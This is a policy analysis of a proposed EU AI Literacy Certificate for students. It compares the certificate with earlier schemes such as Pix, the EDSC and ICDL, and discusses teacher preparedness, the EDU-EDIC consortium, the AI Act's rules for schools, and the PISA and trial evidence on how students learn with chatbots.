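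The OECD plans to measure most attitudes with the questionnaire, separately from the test. The questions may cover students' feelings about AI and their willingness to consider evidence against their own opinions. A ministry can learn something about its students from the answers, and no individual student gains anything by lying.

Some attitudes may still enter the test. In one sample task, "To Use AI or Not?", students read several situations and say which ones they would use an AI system such as a chatbot for. There is a correct answer for an exam where the teacher has forbidden AI, but sensible people disagree about using a chatbot to practise a difficult conversation with a friend. A marker could give points for students' reasons, but accepting only one choice as correct would reward students for sharing the examiner's values.

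Simulated tasks partly solve this problem, because developers can see what students do unprompted. If a student checks the author in the news task when the instructions don't mention it, that is better evidence of a critical attitude than her agreement with a statement. But she knows she is taking a test, and may be less careful on her own phone.

This affects one of Mînzatu's four aims more than the others. A student can explain in an exam why it is wise to switch off a chatbot at bedtime but still use one late at night. The Commission could limit the certificate to knowledge and skills, and say so on the certificate.

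## What became of earlier digital skills certificates?

A reliable test is of little use if nobody wants the certificate. The EU previously planned a digital skills certificate, then found too little demand for it. France had more success with Pix, which is free and compulsory for students. The commercial computer driving licence has survived since the 1990s on test fees paid by people and institutions.

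### The European Digital Skills Certificate

The Commission proposed the European Digital Skills Certificate (EDSC) in its Digital Education Action Plan for 2021 to 2027. According to Centeno's *European Digital Skills Certificate Feasibility Study*, the certificate was meant to show people's level on the DigComp scale in a form that governments and employers across Europe might accept.

By April 2023 the idea had changed. The European Commission's factsheet *The European Digital Skills Certificate* (2023) describes the EDSC as a "quality label" for certificates that other organisations issue. Existing providers would apply for the label, and the Commission would not test anyone itself. Finland, Spain, Austria and Romania expressed interest in a pilot to examine minimum requirements, the approval of providers, guidelines for them and funding. The Commission expected to roll out the EDSC in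 2024.

The Commission planned to present the results of the European Digital Skills Certificate pilot and feasibility study on 7 December 2023, according to its *European Digital Skills Certificate final event* (2023), but the full study came out almost a year later. The *European Digital Skills Certificate (EDSC) Feasibility Study*, by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, concluded that the costs would, "at this stage", outweigh the benefits. Employers and certificate holders showed little demand. The certificate would also have needed someone to set the requirements, approve the providers and keep checking them, and many countries were not ready for this. There was also no shortage of certificates, since the Joint Research Centre's *Digital skills certifications* (2024) counts 27 existing schemes in the EU.

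The finding on demand is weaker than it looks because few employers and certificate holders took part in the study. The low turnout may reflect indifference, but busy employers also ignore surveys about things they would welcome.

Nobody appears to have received an EDSC since. The Commission did follow the researchers' other main recommendation and added learning outcomes to DigComp.

The AI Literacy Certificate is for 15-year-olds, so it depends less on employers. But it also needs people to approve and check its issuers, and the study also reported weak demand from schools and training institutions. The Commission has not published a similar study for the new certificate. A small pilot may measure demand better than a year of consultations, provided the Commission is willing to drop the certificate if few schools sign up.

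### Pix, the French certificate

Pix is a public, non-profit organisation that the French state helped to launch in 2016. It runs an online platform where anyone can practise digital skills, and awards a certificate based on a supervised test. Since autumn 2021, students in France have had to take the test at the end of lower secondary school, at about 15, and again towards the end of upper secondary school. Each school's head teacher organises the test sessions.

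The test is adaptive, meaning a student's answers determine how hard the next questions are (Pix, 2024). A student who quickly finds out who runs a website might get a harder search next, and one who fails might get an easier one. This saves time because a strong student would almost certainly get the easy questions right, so her answers would add little information.

The test has 32 questions, and students have at most an hour and 45 minutes, according to Pix (2025). They get an overall score and an estimated level from 1 to 7 in each of 16 competences. Each competence gets an average of only two questions, so the overall score is probably much more reliable than the separate levels.

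Pix (2026) reported that people had taken the test more than 7 million times by March 2026. The number of certificate holders is probably lower, since many students have taken the test at both ages.

The certificate is free for students, but it costs the state money. Pix had a budget of €12 million in 2022 and about 5 million users in education alone, or at most €2.40 per user. This figure excludes the time of teachers and of about 50 "Pix ambassadors" who help schools. Pix's managers could not tell the French school inspectorate how much the education ministry spends in total.

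The best evidence on how schools have received Pix is the inspectors' report, *Certifications, attestations, habilitations dans le système scolaire* (Paulin-Moulard, Pircar and colleagues, 2023). It found that students and families seemed satisfied with Pix, but that students did not always take it seriously. The result did not count towards any exam or school report, and students could choose whether to add their score to their university applications. Classes preparing for the entrance exams of elite colleges tended to treat Pix as a low priority. Pix says that the professional world recognises its certificate, but it gives no figures on hiring or pay.

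### France's compulsory AI courses

France has since added AI to the platform. It began phasing in two short online courses in 2025, and the Ministry of National Education's *2026 Progress Report* (2026) says they have been compulsory since January 2026. Students take them at about 13 and 15, and those starting a basic vocational qualification called the CAP take them in their first year. Pix expects the courses to reach more than 1.5 million students a year.

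One Pix IA course covers how AI works, its environmental impact and ethical questions, and the other covers prompts and bias. Each lasts 30 to 45 minutes and begins with a few diagnostic questions that determine which modules a student gets. Students work in class with an adult present. The courses are intended for training, according to *Déploiement de Pix IA* (2026), a set of slides for head teachers by the Délégation de région académique au numérique éducatif, a regional education office.

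Pix tried out the courses in 140 schools between September and December 2025 and revised them after hearing from more than 7,000 students and 100 teachers. This is a useful precedent for the Commission, which has a similarly tight timetable. But Pix already had a platform, student accounts and a contact in each school, and its courses aren't used to decide who passes.

An hour and a half at most is very little time for AI literacy. It might be enough to explain why chatbots cite sources that don't exist, but not to give students much practice in spotting them. France has made sure that nearly every student gets this hour and a half, though, and a voluntary European certificate could reach far fewer students, even if it involved far more work.

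### The computer driving licence

The name "KI-Führerschein" (AI driving licence) echoes that of an older certificate, the European Computer Driving Licence (ECDL). Finnish computing specialists introduced a national computer driving licence in the late 1980s, and a federation of European computing societies turned it into a European one in the 1990s. Its successor is the International Certification of Digital Literacy (ICDL). Luxembourg's education ministry also uses the driving licence metaphor for a course and certificate called the "Internet-Führerschäin".

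The original licence had seven modules, including word processing, spreadsheets and databases. People took a test for each module at an approved centre, as they still do. They usually pay to register and pay again for each test, and prices vary by country and centre. ICDL has long advertised more than ten million candidates worldwide, but a candidate may have passed only one module or none.

ICDL already sells a module called AI Essentials, with an online course and a test. According to its website, the module covers how AI works, its risks, how to write prompts and how to judge the results. ICDL also says that certified AI skills are "increasingly valued in both education and the world of work", but it has a commercial interest in that claim and offers no data on what happened to the people who bought a certificate.

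There is some better evidence that the older certificate was worth having. Public bodies in Italy, for example, have given applicants extra points for it in recruitment competitions. But this benefit came from the competition rules and doesn't show that holders did their jobs better.

ICDL's long history also shows the advantage of separate modules. When few people still needed a database course, ICDL could sell other modules without replacing the whole certificate. The Commission could likewise add, for instance, a short module on AI agents a year or two after the pilot begins.

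### What makes a certificate valid in another country?

If a student earns the AI Literacy Certificate in Graz and later applies to a vocational school in Tampere, the Finnish school needs to know whether the certificate is genuine, what the student had to learn, and whether a pass in Austria means about the same as a pass in Finland.

The EU already has a tool for the first of these. Europass, its free platform for CVs and qualifications, lets schools and other bodies issue digital credentials with an electronic seal. The seal shows who issued the document, and verification fails if anyone later changes any detail, such as Lena's date of birth. The school in Tampere could check the seal within seconds, without writing to Graz.

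The issuer could describe what Lena learned by following the Council's 2022 recommendation on micro-credentials, which are certificates for short pieces of learning. Ministers agreed on a standard list of information for them, including the learning outcomes, hours of work, type of assessment and how the quality was checked. The Commission hasn't said whether the AI Literacy Certificate will be a micro-credential, but it could easily use the same list.

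Neither tool shows whether the two passes are equivalent. An electronic seal on a certificate is valid even if the test was badly supervised. The Finnish school has to trust that somebody checked the Austrian test, and it may decide to ignore the result anyway.

Language certificates have largely solved this problem. The DELF, the French diploma, uses a scale of levels that schools across Europe know, and an association of language testers has awarded it a quality label. The EDSC label was an attempt to do the same for digital skills, and the cost of checking the tests was one reason it failed. Using one test in every country would be cheaper for the Commission, since there would be only one to check, but countries would have less freedom to adapt the certificate to their own lessons.

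Schools in French-speaking Belgium adopted the whole Pix platform in 2023, so they use the same questions and scale as schools in France.

### What would the certificate tell an employer?

A certificate that nearly everyone holds is not a very useful signal to employers, because it does little to separate people who have a skill from people who don't.

The table compares an easy certificate with a demanding one, using 100 hypothetical applicants for an office apprenticeship. Sixty of them can check an AI-generated text properly, but the employer can't tell which ones.

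| | Easy certificate | Demanding certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who hold it | 95 | 50 |
| Holders who can check a text | 60 of 95 (63%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Others who can check a text | 0 of 5 (0%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |

Without certificates, the employer would be right about 60% of the time to assume an applicant has the skill. The easy certificate raises this to only 63% for those who hold it. The demanding one raises it to 90%, but half of the applicants leave school without it, including 15 who have the skill.

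The last row matters for a voluntary certificate. Everyone in this example had the chance to take the test, but many real applicants will lack the certificate only because their school didn't offer it. An employer who doesn't know this could turn them down unfairly.

Pix gives students a score, so it doesn't have to choose between an easy certificate and a demanding one. Nearly everyone can get the certificate, and employers can still tell a student at level 2 from one at level 6. The Commission could do the same, although a score is less informative to someone who doesn't know the scale.

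The certificate also becomes less useful to employers as it ages. A student who takes the test at 15 and looks for a first full-time job at 19 will have a certificate that covers the AI systems of four years earlier. Employers would learn more by giving the applicant a ten-minute task to do with a chatbot.

Governments can make a certificate valuable even if almost everyone has it. French students take a road safety test at school at about 14 or 15, and anyone under 21 must have passed it to get a driving licence. A ministry could similarly make the AI Literacy Certificate a condition for using certain AI tools at school.

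It may be difficult to make the AI literacy certificate a condition for a diploma. When the French government required students on some higher education courses to take an English test from a private provider, universities went to court. In 2022, France's highest administrative court annulled the rule because a diploma could not depend on a certificate from an outside body. The same objection might apply if a French diploma required a certificate from the Commission or a testing company.

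### Could the certificate get schools to teach AI literacy?

The case for the certificate is stronger if its main purpose is to get schools to teach AI literacy. It then doesn't matter much if employers never look at it. A school that enters its students for a test has to prepare them, and teachers can use the learning outcomes to decide what to cover.

Paulin-Moulard and colleagues similarly think a certificate adds something if it is recognised internationally, if certain jobs require it, or if it leads to training that everyone agrees is necessary. They are wary of certificates that only help some students stand out in skills the curriculum already covers. One of their examples is a mathematics certificate that a French association created for students to mention in university applications. The ministry told universities to disregard it, but can't check whether they do.

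The inspectors' findings on Pix partly support the argument about teaching. Several people they interviewed said that Pix had changed how teachers worked, and the inspectors thought the obligation had made schools more aware of digital skills. But some teachers saw Pix as an extra task with no clear connection to their subject, and there was a risk that they would send students to the platform and stop teaching the skills themselves. Schools had put most of their effort into organising the test. The inspectors concluded that the certificate had little educational value unless teachers used the results in their lessons.

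This evidence comes from interviews, so it can't show how much students learned because of Pix. It also concerns a compulsory certificate, whereas a voluntary one will mostly attract teachers who are already keen on AI literacy, some of whom would have taught it anyway. To find out how much teaching the pilot adds, the Commission could ask schools how many lessons they spent on AI before and after they joined, and compare the change with that in similar schools outside the pilot.

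The Commission can't make AI lessons compulsory, as France could with its own courses, so a certificate is one of the few ways it can encourage them.

### Would well-off schools benefit most?

The inspectors' survey of French secondary schools gives some idea of who takes up a voluntary certificate. It covered spelling courses from private companies, mainly Projet Voltaire, which also sells a certificate. Of the 3,441 schools that replied, about 275 subscribed to such a course, and about 110 offered the certificate. Few subscribers were rural schools or in the state's programme for disadvantaged areas.

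The inspectors also report that a large majority of subscribing schools scored at least 90 on France's index of students' social background. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only 30% of schools answered the survey, and the average for lower secondary schools is a little over 100, so most French schools would score above 90 anyway.

Money is one possible reason for the gap. Subscribing schools paid just over €1,500 a year on average, and a few asked families for between €5 and €30. The inspectors also suggest that parents in better-off areas ask for such courses more often, and that teachers in disadvantaged areas may be more used to helping weak spellers themselves. In more than 60% of the subscribing schools, the idea came from a teacher. A school where staff change every year is less likely to have someone with the time to start such a project.

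A free certificate can reach disadvantaged students. Since 2007, the DELF has been free for newly arrived students in France who are still learning French. In the Lyon area, 2,275 students registered for it in 2018/19, when there were 2,422 new arrivals. Take-up was clearly high, although the two groups don't match exactly because students can take the test for free for up to four years after they arrive. These students had an obvious use for the certificate, and specialist teachers encouraged them to take it.

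The course for Luxembourg's internet licence costs €3 an hour and lasts 20 to 40 hours, so most families pay between €60 and €120, while those on low incomes pay €10.

Even a free test takes up staff time. In the Paris region, the authorities cut the number of students registered for the DELF from 3,051 to 1,960 in a year, mainly because organising the test took so much work.

Teachers may also avoid registering students who might fail. The inspectors noticed this with a voluntary German certificate for students of about 15. Many students struggled to reach the required level by the March test, and their teachers hesitated to register them for fear of discouraging them. If teachers did the same with the AI Literacy Certificate, its pass rate would look excellent, but the students who most needed the lessons might never get them.

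Making a certificate compulsory solves the problem of low take-up but not of unequal results. In some regions, vocational students scored far below general education students on Pix, and apprentices struggled to find time to practise because they spent part of the year at work.

The Commission could reduce these risks by choosing the pilot schools itself, with a fixed share from poor and rural areas, instead of taking the first to apply. It could also pay for the teachers' time and publish figures on who took the test, who passed and who did not take it.

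### Who has reacted to the certificate?

A month after the announcement, the certificate itself has drawn hardly any public reaction. Teachers' associations, parents' groups and technology companies do not appear to have taken a position on it, and no ministry seems to have committed to joining or staying out of the pilot. The teachers' federation ETUCE's comments concern the package as a whole.

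No one has published objections, so the Commission has had nothing to reply to. This is probably more because the plan lacks detail than because people agree with it. A teachers' union can't say much about the workload until it knows whether there will be a test, and a ministry can't judge whether the learning outcomes fit its curriculum until someone writes them.

French teachers' unions opposed using a private company for language certificates, and asked for extra pay for marking tests and conducting oral exams. Some also opposed adding any certificate to a diploma, arguing that the diploma should be enough to show what a student has learned. Unions could raise the same three points about the AI Literacy Certificate, though the Commission could avoid the first by choosing a public body to run the test.

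Companies that sell certificates have reasons both to support and to oppose the plan. Before the announcement, ICDL argued that certificates were a good way to put the EU's digital education policy into practice. A free certificate from the Commission would support that argument but compete with ICDL's own AI module, unless the Commission hired ICDL or one of its rivals to run the tests.

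## Who would teach AI literacy, and with which tools?

Ordinary teachers would have to prepare students for the test, whoever runs it. Most teachers the OECD surveyed in 2024 had not used AI in their work. Some lessons also need AI tools, and European schools rely heavily on companies outside the EU for them.

### How well prepared are teachers?

The best figures on teachers' use of AI come from the Teaching and Learning International Survey (TALIS), in which 280,000 teachers and principals in 55 education systems took part, according to the OECD's *Results from TALIS 2024*. Around one in three lower secondary teachers in OECD countries had used AI in their work in the past year, according to the OECD's *Teaching for today's world*. Chan's *Three-quarters of Singapore teachers use AI, more than double overseas peers* gives an average of 36%. *Using Artificial Intelligence*, from Education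 International, the global federation of teachers' unions, gives 41%, perhaps for a different group of countries. In France the share was 14%, the lowest of the 32 European countries that Euronews (2025) compared.

Teachers answered the survey less than two years after ChatGPT came out, and the share who use AI has surely risen since. The survey's definition of AI also included speech recognition and software that analyses students' results, so some teachers counted as users may never have used a chatbot.

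Using AI is also different from teaching students about it. Among teachers who used AI, 68% did so to read up on a topic or summarise it, and 64% to plan lessons. A teacher who gets worksheets from a chatbot every week may have no idea how developers train one, while a teacher who refuses to use AI could still teach an excellent lesson on checking sources. Teachers' worries about AI already give them some of the material for an AI literacy lesson. Seven in ten thought AI could help students pass off others' work as their own, and about four in ten thought it might amplify biases or put data at risk.

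Three in four teachers who had not used AI said they lacked the knowledge or skills to teach with it. If non-users made up about 64% of all teachers, that group was nearly half of all teachers. A third of non-users felt overwhelmed by having to bring new technology into their lessons. That share was more than half in Croatia and the Flemish part of Belgium, but less than a fifth in Italy. One in ten non-users said their school did not allow AI in teaching.

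Training probably helps teachers use AI. Teachers in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates used AI most and were the most likely to have been trained in it, according to Worlddidac's *AI, Motivation, and Mentorship*. But this doesn't show that the training came first, since keen users may sign up for more courses. Worlddidac is a trade association for companies that supply schools, so it has an interest in concluding that schools should do more with AI.

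Most of the training would have to reach working teachers. According to the European Commission, 40% of Europe's teachers are at least 50, and in Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania and Portugal more than half are. These teachers finished their initial training decades before chatbots were widely available, and the new Teacher Academies will do little for them.

### A separate subject or part of existing ones?

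Some countries already have a subject where AI literacy would fit. Austria made "Digitale Grundbildung" (basic digital education) compulsory in lower secondary schools in 2022. In France, students aged about 15 in general and technological schools study digital science and technology for an hour and a half a week. Schools in countries without such a subject would have to take hours from other subjects or teach AI literacy within them.

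The two approaches require very different staffing. A school with six classes of 15-year-olds, each having one AI lesson a week, would need a specialist for six lessons a week, or about 30% of a full-time post. A region with 500 such schools would need the equivalent of about 150 full-time specialists. These specialists would need to know the subject well, and people who do can often earn more outside teaching.

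If the same schools taught AI literacy in language, mathematics, history and science lessons, each might involve a dozen teachers. The region would then have 6,000 people to train, though a day or two might be enough for each, since a language teacher needs to know why chatbots invent sources but not how to program one. Dividing AI literacy among subjects could also leave topics out. The history and mathematics teachers might each assume that the other covers training data, and the school might not discover the gap until students take the test.

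For a pilot, it seems best to teach AI literacy within existing subjects and give one teacher in each school a few paid hours to keep track of who covers what. Schools wouldn't need to hire anyone, and they could still add a specialist subject later. This approach would work less well if the certificate had a lot of technical content.

### The Commission's guidelines for teachers

In March 2026 the Commission updated its guidelines on the ethical use of AI and data in teaching, which dated from 2022, before chatbots were common. According to Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*, the new version covers generative AI and the AI Act, and warns that general-purpose AI tools may lack safeguards because they were not designed for schools.

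The Commission gives teachers questions to consider, not a list of approved tools. The questions cover human oversight, transparency, explainability, diversity, inclusion, privacy, safety and accountability. Suppose a geography teacher wants a chatbot to comment on her students' essays about flooding. She could apply the Commission's themes like this:

1. Decide whether AI is justified. If students are supposed to practise building an argument, comments may help them, but rewritten paragraphs won't.
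2. Find out what happens to the essays. She should know whether the provider stores them or trains its models on them, and remove students' names in any case.
3. Try the tool on a few old essays, including some by students who are still learning the language, to see if its comments are fair to them.
4. Tell the students that the comments come from an AI system and may be wrong.
5. Read the comments herself and decide on the mark without leaving it to the tool.
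6. Tell students whom to ask if they think a comment is mistaken.

The teacher can do most of this in an afternoon. The second step is much harder, because the answer may be in a long contract that she has never seen, and her school may not be able to help. The Dutch education ministry noted in June that managing digital services was often too complex for small school boards (OCW, 2026). A ministry or a large school authority could check each tool once and publish the result, so that thousands of teachers wouldn't have to try it themselves.

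The guidelines are not binding, so a teacher can skip the third step without breaking any rule, but she may break data protection law if she gets the second step wrong. Mînzatu called teachers "uniquely placed to act as ethical guardians for their students". That is true in the classroom, but teachers have less oversight of what happens on a provider's servers.

### Why do schools depend on companies outside Europe?

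When the Commission asked for comments on its plans in July 2026, it said that schools rely heavily on non-EU providers for cloud hosting, learning platforms and AI tools. It was worried about "vendor lock-in", where leaving a provider is so difficult that a customer stays even if the service gets worse or more expensive. A school that has kept ten years of worksheets, marks and student accounts on one American platform would need months to move them, and its teachers would have to learn a new system. The Commission also thinks this dependence limits how freely schools can choose their teaching methods.

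Schools could switch some services to alternatives today, but these don't work together as well as the large companies' applications, according to a Dutch government letter published by 1848.nl. Many smaller suppliers also run their products on those companies' infrastructure. The letter lists several risks of depending on the large companies, including political pressure, misuse of personal data and worse disruption when a service fails. In the official copy, on Officiële bekendmakingen, the government adds that this dependence can limit schools' and teachers' control over their lessons.

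For example, a reading app from a small Slovenian company might send every text to an American AI model running in an American company's data centre. If the model's owner raised its prices or withdrew from Europe, the app could stop working that day.

### EDU-EDIC

The Commission's answer is EDU-EDIC, the consortium for shared digital and AI services. According to the European Commission's *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC)*, an EDIC is a legal person that the Commission creates at the request of at least three member states. The founding countries write its statutes and decide how to run it. A European Commission (2025) decision allows an earlier consortium, for open digital resources, to own property, hold intellectual property rights, sign contracts and go to court in every member state. EDU-EDIC presumably has the same powers, so it could buy a service for several countries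 at once, which an informal working group of ministries could not.

The consortium's eight founders are Belgium, Croatia, Finland, France, Greece, the Netherlands, Slovenia and Spain, and its seat is in The Hague. Other EU countries could join later, according to BRF's *Technologie im Bildungswesen*. The Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal on 4 November 2026, according to InfoEUROPA's *Decisión Consorcio de Infraestructuras Digitales Europeas para la Educación* (2026). The consortium officially launched on 20 November.

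It will work in four areas, according to the European Commission's *Member States join forces to develop sovereign digital infrastructure on education*:

- common technical standards and secure infrastructure;
- rules and standards for exchanging educational data;
- European AI tools for teaching and learning;
- support for Europe's educational technology companies, most of which are small.

If the data standards work, a student who moves from Ghent to Lille could take her school records and coursework with her, and the new school's software could read them. An AI tool that one country develops could also run on another country's platform.

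The European Commission's *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium launches today to strengthen digital sovereignty in education* gives neither a budget nor a date for the first service. A consortium that exists only formally in November 2026 is unlikely to have a finished AI tool in classrooms by autumn 2027, when the certificate pilot could begin, so the pilot schools will probably use whatever tools they already have.

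### Would it make schools independent?

At the launch, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called the consortium an important step towards technological sovereignty in a sensitive sector. Judith Tielen, the Dutch minister for schools, said it would help schools in the EU "digitally stand on their own feet".

The best argument for joint development is that the countries would share the costs. If a reading tutor cost €40 million to develop (an invented figure), each of the eight countries would pay €5 million. But the eight have at least nine official languages, and a tutor that listens to children read aloud in Finnish would have to be adapted for use in Greece. The saving would be largest for shared technical work, such as secure logins, and smaller for anything that depends on language or curriculum.

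The quality of the European tools is a bigger worry. Students already have the most popular chatbots on their phones. If the European tools were noticeably worse, students would use them in class and go back to ChatGPT for their homework. The consortium could build its tools on the best available model, but that model might well be American. Schools would then still depend on an American company, though less visibly.

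Funding may also run out. The Dutch government funded NOLAI, a national laboratory for AI in education, and two related programmes. In a letter published by 1848.nl, it called them temporary investments in a permanent change. People have to maintain software for as long as schools use it, and teachers are worse off if a tool disappears after four years than if they had never relied on it.

The consortium therefore seems most useful for its standards. If a school can move all its data to a competing provider within a week, it can bargain with its current one even if it never switches. Common standards are also cheaper than a European chatbot and less likely to be out of date in a year.

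In a review of research on technology companies in education, Díez-Gutiérrez (2026) argues for public infrastructure, open-source software, democratic control of data and a say for local communities. EDU-EDIC covers only some of this, and it is also meant to help European companies grow. Replacing American companies with European ones would not in itself protect students, because a European company can collect too much data about children just as easily.

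Better tools would not remove the need for training either. 1848.nl's *Oprichting EDU-EDIC, Europese samenwerking digitale autonomie in het funderend onderwijs* (2026), a Dutch government letter to parliament from the day of the launch, stresses that schools and teachers need to know enough to make sound choices about digital technology themselves.

### What rules apply when schools use AI on students?

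The AI Act restricts some uses of AI in education much more than others. The July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from August 2026.

| Use of AI | Status under the AI Act | Date from which the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring students' emotions from their faces or voices | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
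| A chatbot that talks to students | Must be recognisable as AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Deciding who gets a place at a school | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Marking work or using results to steer a student's learning | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Deciding which level of education a student can enter | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Watching for cheating during tests | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |

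Under the ban, a school may not use a camera system that reports which students look bored, even if the system is accurate and the parents agree.

High-risk systems are legal, but providers must test and document them, manage their data properly and make human oversight possible. A school that uses one has to follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of it and tell students when it helps to make decisions about them. Public schools must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. Exceptions cover systems that only do a narrow preparatory task, such as sorting essays by topic before a teacher marks them.

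The new date falls in the middle of the certificate pilot's first school year. A school could use AI to mark the certificate test in November 2027 without meeting these requirements, but might have to meet them for a test in January 2028. Systems already on the market in December get more time unless their makers change them substantially. It would be odd to use this gap when testing students on the responsible use of AI, and the Commission could avoid this by applying the high-risk rules to the pilot from the start.

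Data protection law applies to all these uses, whatever their risk level. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a school needs a legal basis for handling students' data, a contract with any company that handles it for the school, and often an assessment of the risks. Consent is usually a poor basis, because a student can't easily say no to her teacher. If an online service asks a child under 16 for consent, a parent must agree. Countries can lower this age limit to as low as 13, so a 15-year-old can agree alone in Estonia but not in Germany.

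Companies add their own age limits. In 2025, OpenAI let people use ChatGPT from the age of 13 with a parent's permission, while Anthropic restricted its chatbot Claude to adults. A teacher who told a class of 15-year-olds to open private Claude accounts would have been asking them to break Anthropic's rules. School versions can have different conditions, which is another reason for an authority to sign one contract instead of leaving the arrangements to teachers.

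### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia has gone further than most of the EU in giving students AI tools. President Alar Karis announced the AI Leap programme in February 2025. Its name recalls the Tiger Leap, which brought computers and the internet to Estonian schools in the 1990s. A foundation runs AI Leap with money from the state and private donors.

The programme began in September 2025. In its first year it was to cover 20,000 students in the tenth and eleventh grades, mostly aged 16 or 17, and 3,000 teachers. The plan was to add vocational schools and the next tenth grade in 2026, and reach about 58,000 students and 5,000 teachers by 2027.

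Teachers were the first to receive training and AI accounts, and they worked in groups at their schools to try out ways of using AI in their subjects. Students got access later in the school year. A survey had found that more than 90% of upper secondary students already used chatbots for schoolwork, so the programme aimed more to change how students used AI than to bring it into schools.

The main tools are American. Estonia signed an agreement with OpenAI for a school version of ChatGPT and also worked with Google. OpenAI adapted its chatbot for the students so that it tends to reply with questions instead of answers. Estonia, a country of 1.4 million people, persuaded one of the world's largest AI companies to make this change without building any infrastructure of its own. But OpenAI could reverse the change, and it gains a generation of users who know its chatbot better than competitors'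 chatbots. Estonia is not among the founders of EDU-EDIC.

Estonia, a small country, got its programme going in about seven months. That is encouraging for the Commission, which has about ten. But Estonia planned for one teacher for every seven students. At that ratio, the EU's roughly 4.5 million 15-year-olds would need more than 600,000 trained teachers. Researchers at the University of Tartu and Stanford are working with OpenAI to measure the effect on what students learn, which will take longer.

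### Singapore builds its own tools

Singapore has done what EDU-EDIC hopes to do. Its education ministry has gradually added AI to the Student Learning Space, a national platform for schools, according to the OECD. One tool recommends exercises based on a student's earlier answers, another comments on short written answers, and a third helps teachers analyse what a whole class has written.

The platform also has a chatbot that guides students by asking questions, as Estonia's does, but in Singapore teachers control it. They can limit how many messages a student sends, so that the student doesn't rely on it too much, and can read the conversation afterwards. Reading it would help a teacher see whether the student had checked an answer or simply accepted it. But it may discourage shy students from asking questions they think are stupid, and European schools would need a good reason under the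 GDPR to do it routinely.

Chan reported that three quarters of Singapore's teachers use AI, and that 82% say it helps them write or improve lesson plans. The ministry also wants students to learn how AI works and what its risks are. A single ministry in a rich city-state can decide on a platform, pay for it and train the teachers who use it. EDU-EDIC has to get eight countries to agree on each of these steps, and in Belgium three language communities are responsible for education.

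## Does teaching AI literacy help, or should schools restrict AI?

The case for the certificate depends mainly on whether lessons about AI change how students use it, which is a separate question from whether students learn more when they use AI. An experiment in which students practise algebra with a chatbot can't show whether a lesson about chatbots would have made them more careful. If they learn less with the chatbot, the result could be used to argue either for banning chatbots or for teaching students to use them better.

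### What did PISA 2025 find about students who use AI?

In the 2025 round of PISA, the OECD asked students for the first time how often they used AI chatbots for schoolwork. *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the results, reports that only 14% of students in OECD countries said they never or almost never used one for any of four purposes: summarising a text, starting research on a new topic, drafting a written assignment, or "to help me learn". According to *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, 46% used a chatbot at least weekly to help them learn.

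Students who never or almost never let chatbots draft their texts scored 509 points on average in science, while those who did so every day or almost every day scored 481, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). The 28-point gap is a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. That is considerable for an average, but the two groups overlap a great deal. A randomly chosen student from the daily group would still outscore one from the other group about four times in ten.

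The results differ for students who use AI "to help me learn". After the OECD accounted for family background, weekly users did about as well as non-users, while daily and occasional users did somewhat worse.

These are correlations, and weak skills may lead to AI use as well as the other way round, because a student who finds writing hard has more reason to ask a chatbot for a draft. Family wealth is a less likely explanation. Non-users tend to come from poorer families and frequent users from richer ones, and richer students usually score higher, so wealth may even hide part of the gap. Comparing countries doesn't settle the matter either, since students in Japan and Estonia use AI for schoolwork less than those in Korea and Singapore, yet all four countries score well above average in science.

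The OECD was careful with these findings, writing that "at first glance, the PISA data aren't positive". The European Commission was less careful in the summary of *Friend or foe?* (2026), which came out two weeks after the PISA results. The Commission wrote that students learn more when they engage constructively with generative AI, and can learn less when they take its answers at face value. It based this on experiments but added that PISA 2025 had "confirmed" the result. PISA can't confirm it, because nobody assigned students to use AI in one way or the other, so the experiments have to support the claim by themselves.

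### What do experiments show about learning with AI?

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University published a review of the experiments. They collected 1,686 papers on AI in education and judged that 52 gave strong evidence of cause and effect. In most of the 52, researchers assigned the AI tool at random, so the groups were similar at the start. However, most of the students were at university, and the reviewers used a language model for the first round of screening, which may have excluded some good studies.

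In a trial in Türkiye, Bastani and colleagues had about 1,000 high school students practise mathematics in four 90-minute sessions over a semester. Some used GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window. Others used a version that drew on guidance from teachers and gave hints without revealing the answer. Afterwards the students took an exam without AI.

The ordinary chatbot improved students' grades during practice but lowered their exam results by 17%. The version with hints largely prevented the drop. Students with the ordinary chatbot seem to have collected answers instead of practising how to find them. *Artificial Intelligence in Classrooms* (Chounta, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, uses the OECD's term for this kind of result, the "AI learning paradox".

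In Sierra Leone, a Google team and its partners got a much better result. For eight weeks, teachers used Google's Gemini Guided Learning in half of their mathematics lessons. The 1,423 students, in grades 7 and 8, worked in pairs towards goals set by the teacher, then discussed the work as a class. Their scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with classes that had normal lessons, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

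That is a large gain for eight weeks, but Google was testing its own product. The lessons also changed in other ways, and pair work and class discussion may have produced some of the gain. Students who were already good at mathematics gained more than the others, so a tool like this could raise the average while widening the gap between stronger and weaker students.

A trial in England by Kreijkes and colleagues tested the students closest to the certificate's age group. They asked 344 students aged 14 and 15 to study two texts by taking notes, using a chatbot, or doing both. Students who took notes, with or without the chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who only used the chatbot. Yet students preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped them more.

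The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model now. A current model would explain the texts better, but that might not fix the underlying problem. Students remember more when they have to put a text into their own words, and a better explanation gives them less reason to do so. The finding would also make a good AI literacy lesson. A teacher could repeat the experiment in class, ask students which method felt more useful, and give them a short test a week later.

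Other trials found little or no benefit. Oreopoulos and colleagues added an AI tutor to a mathematics platform for 6,997 students at 20 American schools. The students worked more slowly and answered fewer questions, and they did no better overall on a later test.

Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more promising when students use it to understand something than when they use it to produce work, but that neither use helps consistently. The Commission's view is similar and has the same important weakness. Researchers can randomly assign who gets a chatbot, but students mostly decide how to use it. If students who ask for explanations learn more than those who ask for finished essays, the reason may be that they were already more interested in the subject.

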